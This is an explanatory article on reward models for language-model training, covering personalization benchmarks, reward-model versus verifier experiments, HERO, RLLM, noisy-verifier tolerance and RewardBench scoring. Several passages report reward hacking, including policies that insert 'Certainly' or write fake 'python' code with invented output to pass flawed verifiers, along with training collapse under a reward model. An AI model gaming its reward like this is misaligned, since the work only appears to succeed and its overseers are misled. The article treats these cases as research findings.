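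Random guessing would score 50% on this benchmark. The best result in any subject area was 75.94%, from Google's Gemini-3-Flash acting as a judge. Across all three areas combined, the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 68.8% and the 1B version 67.3%. The larger model leads by about 20 points on *RewardBench 2*, so its advantage there has little to do with what individual users prefer.

The low scores are partly a result of the test's design. By default, Ma and colleagues did not show the reward models any information about the user, because models that hadn't been trained to use such profiles did worse with them. Without that information, a reward model can only succeed where the user's preferences overlap with general ones, or where the rejected answer is a bit worse. The scores still reflect the usual situation in training, where the reward model sees a prompt and an answer but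 nothing about the user.

Reward models designed for personalization did no better here. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds on top of Llama 3.1 8B, and none exceeded 68% in any area. The dataset has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a user's history had little data to learn from.

### When an average is good enough

For many purposes it doesn't matter that a reward model averages over people, because nearly everyone wants working code, accurate facts and a condolence note that isn't callous. When language models labeled the Skywork data, they rated 74% of pairs as low in controversy, 20% as medium and 6% as high. Human checkers agreed with 91% of the ratings they sampled. The dataset is full of coding and factual questions, so a developer of a counselling service should expect more disagreement.

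Averaging fails where informed people disagree and more information wouldn't settle it. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a condolence note that mentions God and 40% prefer one that doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores the religious note higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points. It would learn the same gap if every labeller were nearly indifferent and chose the religious note six times in ten. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether people are divided or nearly indifferent.

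Optimization then amplifies the majority's preference. If a policy initially writes each kind of note half the time and β is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the religious note by exp(0.405 / 0.05), or about 3,300, where 0.405 is the gap of 0.41 before rounding. The policy would then write the religious note 99.97% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it. A β of 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, but the policy would learn much more slowly from preferences that everybody shares.

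People disagree about religion, but also about questions that developers treat as settled. In one safety example from *RewardBench 2*, the user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer marked correct is a refusal that cites the risk of infection. Many sensible people would rather explain how to sterilize the needles to someone who is going to do it anyway. Malik and colleagues removed several contested categories from the safety section, which makes the benchmark fairer but makes a high score weak evidence of how a reward model handles those categories.

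Curation has a similar effect on training data. Liu and colleagues gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where an annotator couldn't decide. They did this because, in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as plain-text formatting. Writing down which preference each pair was meant to express helped to avoid this, but the team left the finding out of its main results because they thought it hadn't been studied enough.

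## How does training on a reward model compare with training on a verifier?

Training on a reward model and training on a verifier usually use different prompts as well as different rewards, so either could explain a difference in results. Yin and colleagues separated the two effects by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model not yet tuned to follow instructions, with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts in each run. They changed only the source of the prompts and the source of the reward.

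### The same training with different prompts and rewards

The Math prompts were competition problems with known answers. The Web prompts also had reference answers and were mostly science and engineering questions. The Chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics. A rule checked the Math answers, and a small language model compared the Web answers with their references. The 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was the reward model for all three kinds of prompt.

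Yin and colleagues tested the policies on mathematics, science and code, and on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For these two sets, an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the policy's win rate, which AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks. AIME is a difficult high-school math competition, and HumanEval tests short Python programs.

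| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Model-based verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
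| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Rule for Math, reward model for Chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

The policy trained on chat data with the reward model solved only three fewer MATH500 problems than the policy trained on math with a rule-based verifier, and it scored twice as high on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained with the verifier did slightly better on AIME, the hardest of the math tests.

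Replacing the verifier with a reward model while keeping the prompts fixed had a smaller effect. On Math prompts, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points and lowered the MATH500 score by 1 point. On Web prompts, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.7 points, probably because explanations of an economics question can differ in more ways than solutions to a competition problem. Training with the reward model consistently gave scores a few points lower on MBPP, a second coding benchmark.

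The Math policy trained with a rule and the Chat policy differ by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. The change of reward accounts for 4.4 of those points and the change of prompts for 26.9. No run combines chat prompts with a verifier, since there is nothing to check the answers against. In this experiment, the reward model helped mainly by making it possible to train on chat prompts.

### Why chat training improved mathematics

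Surprisingly, training a model on requests for hotel tips can improve its algebra. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some of what makes an answer correct. Another possible explanation is that the base model could already solve many of these problems, and almost any sensible training would have brought out that ability.

Several of their results suggest this. After one pass through the prompts, MATH500 scores had already risen to between 75.6 and 77.2 in the four single-source runs tested at that stage. A policy trained on 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000 reached 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once, not far below the Chat policy's 36.7% or the 38.9% for the Math policy trained with a rule.

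The base model also often failed to stop writing. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of its answers hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% for the Math policy trained with a rule. A verifier discourages this too, since an answer that never ends has no final result to check. Learning to stop may largely explain why training on math problems raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9.

Yin and colleagues attribute the math gains to better reasoning, because the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. However, they counted endlessly repeated text as a reasoning error, so part of the fall could also come from the model learning to finish its answers.

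The experiment doesn't include a run with random rewards, so we can't tell how much of the math gain depends on the reward. This matters especially for Qwen models, because *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a Qwen2.5 math model improved even with random rewards. Most of the field has the same problem, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model.

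Yin and colleagues repeated four runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training on math with a rule-based reward raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, which is consistent with the base model's large gain having come from learning to behave like an assistant. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the score to 35.1. On MATH500, the two trained models scored 46.8 and 47.2, up from 43.6. The reward model's advantage on open-ended requests therefore holds up better in the instruction-tuned model than the improvement in mathematics, which is small for both rewards.

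### Using both rewards

Yin and colleagues trained on half math and half chat prompts, scoring either everything with the reward model or the math half with a rule-based verifier. Using the verifier raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5. A second run with the reward model alone reached 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as with the verifier, which weakens their conclusion that a verifier helps a little on competition math. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the difference between the repeated runs, and may come from dividing the reward model's scores by 20, which reduces the influence of the chat prompts.

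They also trained with the two rewards in sequence. Training on Math with the rule and then on Chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500, the best of any 4B run, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The reverse order gave 80.4 and 80.2. But these policies had twice as much training as the others, and they scored only 48.8 and 52.2 respectively on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone. Training on Chat and then on Web questions, instead of Math, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 60.4.

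The choice among three Skywork reward models made little difference on most tests:

| Reward model | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, built on Llama | 78.6 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| 4B, built on Qwen | 80.0 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| 8B, built on Llama | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that a small reward model is enough. That seems right for this family, but all three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the comparison is weak evidence about reward models from other developers.

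### Do the reward and the test share the same tastes?

An LLM judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored the open-ended tasks, and language models labeled most of the reward model's training data. If the judge and the labeling models favor the same surface features, a policy can score higher by learning those features without becoming more useful.

The Chat policy's longer answers seem to explain little of its Arena-Hard lead over the Math policy trained with a rule. Its median AlpacaEval answer was 729 tokens long, against 434 for the Math policy. Arena-Hard has a version of its score that statistically removes the effect of length and of formatting such as headings and lists. On that version, the Chat policy still led by 77.0 to 62.8, a gap only one point smaller than without the adjustment.

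Yin and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, judge three of the policies again. The Chat policy still won, but by less:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with rule | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web with verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat with reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

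These checks make it unlikely that the advantage comes only from answer length or one judge's biases. They can't rule out biases that language models share, such as a bias toward confident or flattering answers, and no humans rated the policies.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The Chat policy scored 45.1 on AlpacaEval 2 two thirds of the way through training and 61.2 at the end. The Math policy stayed just under 30 over that period, so the gap doubled in the last third of the run. Scores on Arena-Hard were steadier, and the runs with chat prompts all finished close together on it.

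The runs were short, at 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, or about three hours on eight GPUs. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, scoring 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 for Chat and 35.6 for Math with a rule. The runs used no KL penalty, the usual protection against overoptimisation. The policies did well without it for 60 rounds, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence of how they would do in a run ten times as long.

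### HERO: ranking answers within the verifier's groups

For a math problem with a reference answer, a developer can use the verifier to separate right from wrong and the reward model to rank the answers on each side. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version of this HERO. The policy writes a group of answers, and a rule divides them into those that pass and those that fail. Within each side, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With s for the rescaled score, the reward is

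r = −α + 2αs if the answer fails, and r = 1 − β + 2βs if it passes

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for others. At 0.05, every failing answer scores between −0.05 and 0.05 and every passing answer between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model cannot rank a failing answer above a passing one.

HERO was designed for mathematics, but the four condolence notes from earlier show how the formula works. Three of them pass the rule, with scores from −3.0 to 2.0. The stiff note's score of 1.0 is four fifths of the way up that range, so its s is 0.8 and its reward is 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.03. The note with the banned word is the only one that fails, and its s is 0.

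| Note | Rule | Reward model's score | HERO reward | GRPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, follows both rules | Pass | 2.0 | 1.05 | +0.66 |
| Stiff, follows both rules | Pass | 1.0 | 1.03 | +0.62 |
| Warm, contains "sorry for your loss" | Fail | 2.6 | −0.05 | −1.73 |
| "She was 91. These things happen." | Pass | −3.0 | 0.95 | +0.45 |

GRPO now clearly discourages the note that breaks the rule, whatever its score. It still reinforces both the warm note and the callous one, with the warm note reinforced only slightly more.

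This changes when all four notes pass. A verifier alone would then give every note the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing. Under HERO the rewards still differ by up to 0.1, and GRPO enlarges these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If the reward model's scores stay the same, the results are exactly those of the reward model alone, with −1.67 for the callous note. The policy can keep learning, but the narrow range no longer limits the reward model's influence. The same happens when every answer fails, and the policy then learns to write the wrong answers that the reward model scores highest.

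HERO also gives more weight, up to a limit, to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The published formula multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same weight, but GRPO would cancel that weight when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. The training code presumably applies the weight after the division or skips the division. If it skips the division, the narrow range HERO sets for the reward model's scores would keep their influence small even when all the answers pass the verifier.

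Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 math problems at a time, using the math reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The table gives average accuracy on test problems that a rule can easily check and on those where GPT-4o had to compare the answer with the reference.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
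| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

HERO wins every comparison, with much larger margins when the rule works well on the training problems. On hard-to-check problems, it leads the reward model by only 1.7 and 2.8 points. One of the comparisons may contain an error, because the reward model's published scores on four benchmarks are identical for this training set and a mixed one.

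Most of the benefit came from ranking the answers that the verifier rejected. Ranking only those answers gave 68.4% accuracy on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 65.2% from ranking only the answers it accepted. Some rejected answers are correct, and the reward model can rank these above the others. Using a 72B reward model instead of a 7B one made no clear difference.

After training on easy-to-check problems, adding the two rewards with equal weights gave 58.7 and 61.4 on the two kinds of test, which is better than either reward alone. HERO improves on that, but these results don't support Tao and colleagues' claim that simply adding the rewards performs poorly.

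They also report training with a reward model alone. On hard-to-check training problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy held steady at around 80%. The 55.1 in the table must therefore come from a point before the collapse or from a different run. Yin and colleagues saw no collapse, but they used a different reward model and different prompts.

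### RLLM: training a reasoning model to judge the policy's answers

*RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) replaced the ordinary reward model with a generative one. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning, and the judge was Qwen3-32B.

They first had the policy write 16 answers to each of many hard-to-check math problems. A still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked these as correct or incorrect, and they kept a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They then trained the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched GPT-OSS-120B's and 0 otherwise. This raised its accuracy on unseen answers from 70% to 81%. They then froze the judge and used its scores to train the policy on 3,000 hard-to-check problems, without reference answers.

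| Reward | Average on five math competitions |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 36.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, untrained | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge, untrained | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, untrained | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

The untrained 32B judge accounts for 6.7 of the 8.2 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from using a large model that reasons. Training the judge adds only 1.5 points. The 32B judge takes far more compute to run than the 8B reward model.

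The source of a judge's training examples appears to matter. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two more 32B judges in the same way, but on answers from a weaker Llama model or from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both judges became more accurate on answers like those in their training data, but this did not lead to a better policy. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers didn't help either.

The Skywork model that raised MATH500 by 7.6 points for Yin and colleagues added less than one point here, despite ranking first on RewardBench 2. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, had plenty of ability that almost any training could bring out. The policy here, Qwen3-1.7B, probably had much less left to bring out after Alibaba's own training. The verifier's advantage was also clearer on this policy. Training on easy-to-check problems gave a score of 39.6 with a rule-based verifier, 37.3 with the Skywork model,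 and 41.2 with the trained judge, which did not see the reference answers. Chat training with an ordinary reward model is therefore unlikely to match a verifier on mathematics when the policy has already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report results for ordinary chat, but with an untrained judge. Qwen3-1.7B compared its own answers in pairs, and the resulting policy scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2, against 43.0 with the Skywork reward model. It won 14.7% of creative writing comparisons, compared with 8.4% using Skywork and 15.8% using Athene-RM-8B, another public reward model. These results support using a language model as the judge for chat, but they don't test the training method that worked for math.

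### How many wrong rewards can training tolerate?

The untrained 1.7B judge graded only 57% of answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, but training with it still improved the policy. Results like this suggest that a reward doesn't have to be very accurate to improve a policy.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues argue that cheap LLM judges are good enough for scoring medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. They screened 52 models as judges, selected 12 and used them to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored the results. The 8B policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive Google model, were on average 1 point worse than those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the expensive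 models. A rule that picked the cheapest judge with adequate accuracy did 2.7 points worse on average, and 6.2 points worse on the full set of medical questions.

The title slightly overstates the evidence. The team chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results of the policies trained with it. They never trained a policy with the three expensive judges, so nobody knows how much better those policies might have been.

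In some cases, a model's agreement with the expensive judges also poorly predicted how good a policy it would train. On the difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.76, and using it as the judge produced one of the best policies. Qwen3-8B had about the same F1 score when it judged its own answers, but training on those judgments made it worse. The team doesn't know why, and it did not specifically test whether policies were exploiting their judges' biases.

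Random errors are easier to study because researchers can add them deliberately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on small programming problems and reversed the test results for some groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the policy scored within 1 point of one trained on clean results, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost 3 points. With 30% reversed, it lost about 2 points, and with 40% or more, it did much worse.

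GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the average signal. This matches the J of 0.6 for random errors of 20% in each direction. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so the policy had no pattern to learn. When the same team used a 4B language model to predict the test results, the policy peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean results and 0.487 before training.

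Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that do follow a pattern. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, with a verifier that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw:

| Flaw in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
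| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

The policy could avoid the rejected format and keep learning. In the "Certainly" case, it added the word to mostly correct solutions, and nearly every answer earned a 1, which left little to learn from. In the "python" case, it began to write imitation code and an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

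A reward model's errors are more systematic than random. The same network scores every answer, so if it overrates long or confident answers, it does so in every round, and the policy can learn to produce them. Training's tolerance for 20% or 30% random errors therefore doesn't carry over to a reward model that ranks 20% or 30% of pairs wrongly.

A reward model has one advantage over a flawed verifier: its scores are not capped at 1. Suppose it adds half a point for the phrase "words cannot express". Once every condolence note contains the phrase, they all get the same bonus, and GRPO can again compare them on tact. A bonus for length is harder to equalize, because the policy can keep writing longer notes until it reaches the token limit.

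## How do reward benchmarks rank models, and how precise are the rankings?

Developers often choose which reward model to download by its score on a benchmark. A reward benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with good and bad answers. The score is the reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of prompts on which it scores a good answer above the bad ones. Computing it takes little time because it doesn't require training a policy. Malik and colleagues report that *RewardBench 2* takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and half an hour on one with 70 billion.

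### The first RewardBench

The first benchmark of this kind with a public ranking was *RewardBench* (2024), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Each of its 2,985 prompts has one preference pair, and a reward model gets the pair right when it scores the chosen answer higher. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes building pairs with a subtle but checkable difference, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

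Ai2's leaderboard page on Hugging Face groups the prompts into four sections:

| Section | Prompts | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a weak model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question against an answer to a similar question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a dangerous answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |

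The overall score is a weighted average of these four main sections and a fifth score from older preference datasets. Ai2 gave the fifth score half the weight of each main section because anyone can train on those datasets' public training sets. The main sections have equal weight but very different sizes, so one Chat prompt affects the overall score about four times as much as an average Reasoning prompt.

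A reward model can rank some pairs correctly from length alone. In one Chat subset, the chosen answers average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, so a model that scored longer answers higher would be right most of the time. The same model would fail on requests for dangerous information, where the chosen refusals average 597 characters and the rejected answers 1,828.

Reward models soon scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that the best score had risen from 95.1% to 97.8% by July 2025. With so few errors left, a one-point lead may depend on a few ambiguous or mislabeled pairs. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *RewardBench*, lists the benchmark as saturated, and Ai2 has frozen the ranking.

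### Building RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts for the successor and kept 1,865. About 70% are questions people typed into chatbots, taken from an unreleased part of the WildChat collection. They checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. Many earlier reward benchmarks reuse questions from such tests, which makes it hard to tell whether a reward model can judge new answers or has seen the questions before.

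Outside the Ties domain, every prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones:

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the team established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | A program checked it |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
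| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should decline | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's actual question | The wrong answers respond to altered questions |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several valid answers | The team wrote and checked the items |

In the Factuality domain, some wrong answers were ordinary model mistakes, and others came from models told to add subtle errors. One wrong answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the items where the two models disagreed, roughly 30% of the total. Reward models missed the ordinary mistakes more often than the deliberate ones, but there were too few ordinary mistakes to make up the whole domain.

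The Math domain needed the most careful checking. Several models each produced five solutions to a problem, and the most common result became the provisional answer. A small Llama model then compared solutions with that answer, and people verified every item. One problem asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute scalene, while one of the wrong answers claims that 80° is greater than 90°.

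In the precise instruction domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a well-written answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a poor one that obeys it, and it isn't obvious which is better. The benchmark also omits constraints that ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

The team checked the Focus items less closely, confirming that the method for creating them worked but not verifying every item. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the answers to the altered versions became the wrong answers to the original. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer covers the bombings' effect on international relations and another covers their effect on the environment.

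The Safety items mainly test whether a reward model wrongly prefers answers that comply. Each item has one answer that declines, at least in part, and three that comply, so a reward model that always favored refusals would do well. That model would do poorly on the 250 harmless prompts in the first *RewardBench* that sound dangerous.

### Scoring an item by hand

In every domain except Ties, a reward model gets a point for an item only if it scores the right answer highest of the four. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gives the correct solution to the triangle problem 1.4 and the wrong ones 0.9, −0.2 and 1.6. The correct solution scores higher than two of the three wrong ones, but the model gets no point. Random scoring would get the point 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a benchmark with two answers per item.

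Ties has its own score because its prompts have several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow," a good reward model should score every rainbow color above every incorrect answer, without strongly preferring one color. The table shows invented scores from two reward models for some possible answers.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 2.6 |
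| Indigo | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both reward models pass the first test, since even their lowest-scoring right answer scores above pink. The second test compares the margin between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one with the spread among the right answers. A passes because its margin of 1.2 exceeds its spread of 0.8, but B fails because its margin is only 0.5 and its spread is 2.5. A policy trained on B's scores would gain more reward by switching from indigo to red than from pink to indigo, and would probably end up always answering "red."

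The Ties score is a weighted average of the two test scores. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard page gives the weights, so readers can't calculate B's exact score from the published description.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, one Ties prompt has nearly five times the influence of one Focus prompt.

An average score can also hide a large change in one category. *VERA* (2026), a study of methods for adapting LLM judges, used *RewardBench 2* to test judges before and after adaptation. The 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on Safety fell from 81.1% to 57.3%, while its average rose from 67.1% to 67.4%.

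### Scoring an LLM judge

Malik and colleagues prompted LLM judges in two ways. In the first, the judge receives all four answers and picks the best. In the second, it receives one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the evaluation program uses the ratings as rewards.

Judges often give several answers the same rating. If the right answer shares the top rating with one wrong answer, the item earns half a point. A three-way tie earns a third, and a four-way tie a quarter. A judge that gave everything an 8 would therefore score 25%, the same as by guessing.

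Each judge's published score is the better of its two results. This slightly favors judges, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. But commercial models may have lost points on Safety when their providers' filters blocked a request.

A judge's score seems to depend heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% as a judge on the Factuality domain, even though it had helped select the right answers there. The most likely explanation is that it looked specifically for the most accurate answer during selection, whereas the benchmark's prompts are more general.

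### The published standings

At the launch in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). It is only seventh in the later table that Malik and colleagues published at the ICLR 2026 conference. That table's newest entries date from mid-2025, so it shows the standings in the second half of that year and leaves out more recent judges. These are its top seven, along with Claude Opus 4, which tied for ninth:

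| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B Llama | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit, Llama 70B (judge) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
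| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B Qwen3 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The paper's introduction says leading models score below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on math. Those figures are out of date, since the best scores in the table are 66.3% and 89.8%.

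The top-ranked model is a small reward model that scores well in almost every category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than it on Math but 18 points lower on Focus. The Math column is a better guide than the average for choosing a reward model to grade solutions to open-ended math questions.

The order below first place also depends on which domains one counts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of instructions for judges, leaves out Ties because the format doesn't fit its method. Averaging the other five domains in the table above widens the leader's advantage from 2.0 to 4.2 points and moves the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 from sixth place to third. *VERA* keeps Ties but has the judge simply select an answer, so its averages aren't comparable with the published ones either.

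### Two answers or four?

The number of answers per item makes an even larger difference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether generative reward models choose answers for good reasons, converted *RewardBench 2* into pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1% on the pairs, against 79.5% in the four-answer format. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored 85.3% on the pairs, which is higher than the four-answer leader's 84.1%, but the pairs are an easier test.

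A judge is less likely to win three comparisons than one. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that won 90.1% of them would win all three on 73% of items (0.901 cubed). But they share the same right answer, so an error in scoring that answer tends to shift all three results in the same direction. If each answer's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise of constant size, a judge that wins 90.1% of pairs would pick the right answer from four about 78% of the time.

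That rough estimate is close to Gemini's actual score of 79.5%, so the format could explain nearly the whole gap. The two tests also differed in how they prompted the judge and averaged the results. Lai and colleagues weight pairs equally rather than domains, but weighting by prompts would raise Gemini's four-answer score only to about 80.4%.

Researchers can keep the original difficulty of a four-answer item when the judge compares only two answers at a time. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, pairs the right answer with each of the three wrong ones, and the judge must choose the right answer all three times to earn the point. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would score 12.5%. Giving each answer a random score would earn 25%, because the right answer keeps the same score in all three comparisons, while the coin tosses are independent.

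The pairwise scores are also close together, which makes it hard to distinguish between models. Lai and colleagues tested 20 models, ranging from GPT-5 to models small enough to run on one graphics card. All of them scored between 82.7% and 93.4%, and most were near 90%.

### How large is the margin of error?

The 160 prompts about precise instructions are a small sample of all the prompts that Malik and colleagues could have written. With another 160, the same reward model would get a somewhat different score. For a score p on n prompts, the usual 95% margin is

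margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The leader scored 66.3% on precise instructions, so its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.663 × 0.337 / 160), or 7.3 points either way. The next table applies the formula to all six domains. These margins are calculated from the published scores, not taken from the paper. The margin for Ties is approximate because that score isn't a simple percentage of correct items.

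| Domain | Prompts | Leader's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ± 3.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | ± 7.3 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | ± 6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ± 1.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ± 1.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | ± 7.6 |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | ± 2.1 |

To get the margin for the average, one adds the squares of the six margins, takes the square root and divides by six. The result, 2.1 points, is about the same as the gap between first and second place.

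About 90% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from precise instructions, math and Ties, which together have only 24% of the prompts. Strong reward models differ little on Safety and Focus, so much of the difference between their scores also comes from these three small domains. Adding a few hundred prompts to the three domains would improve the ranking's precision more than adding the same number to Focus.

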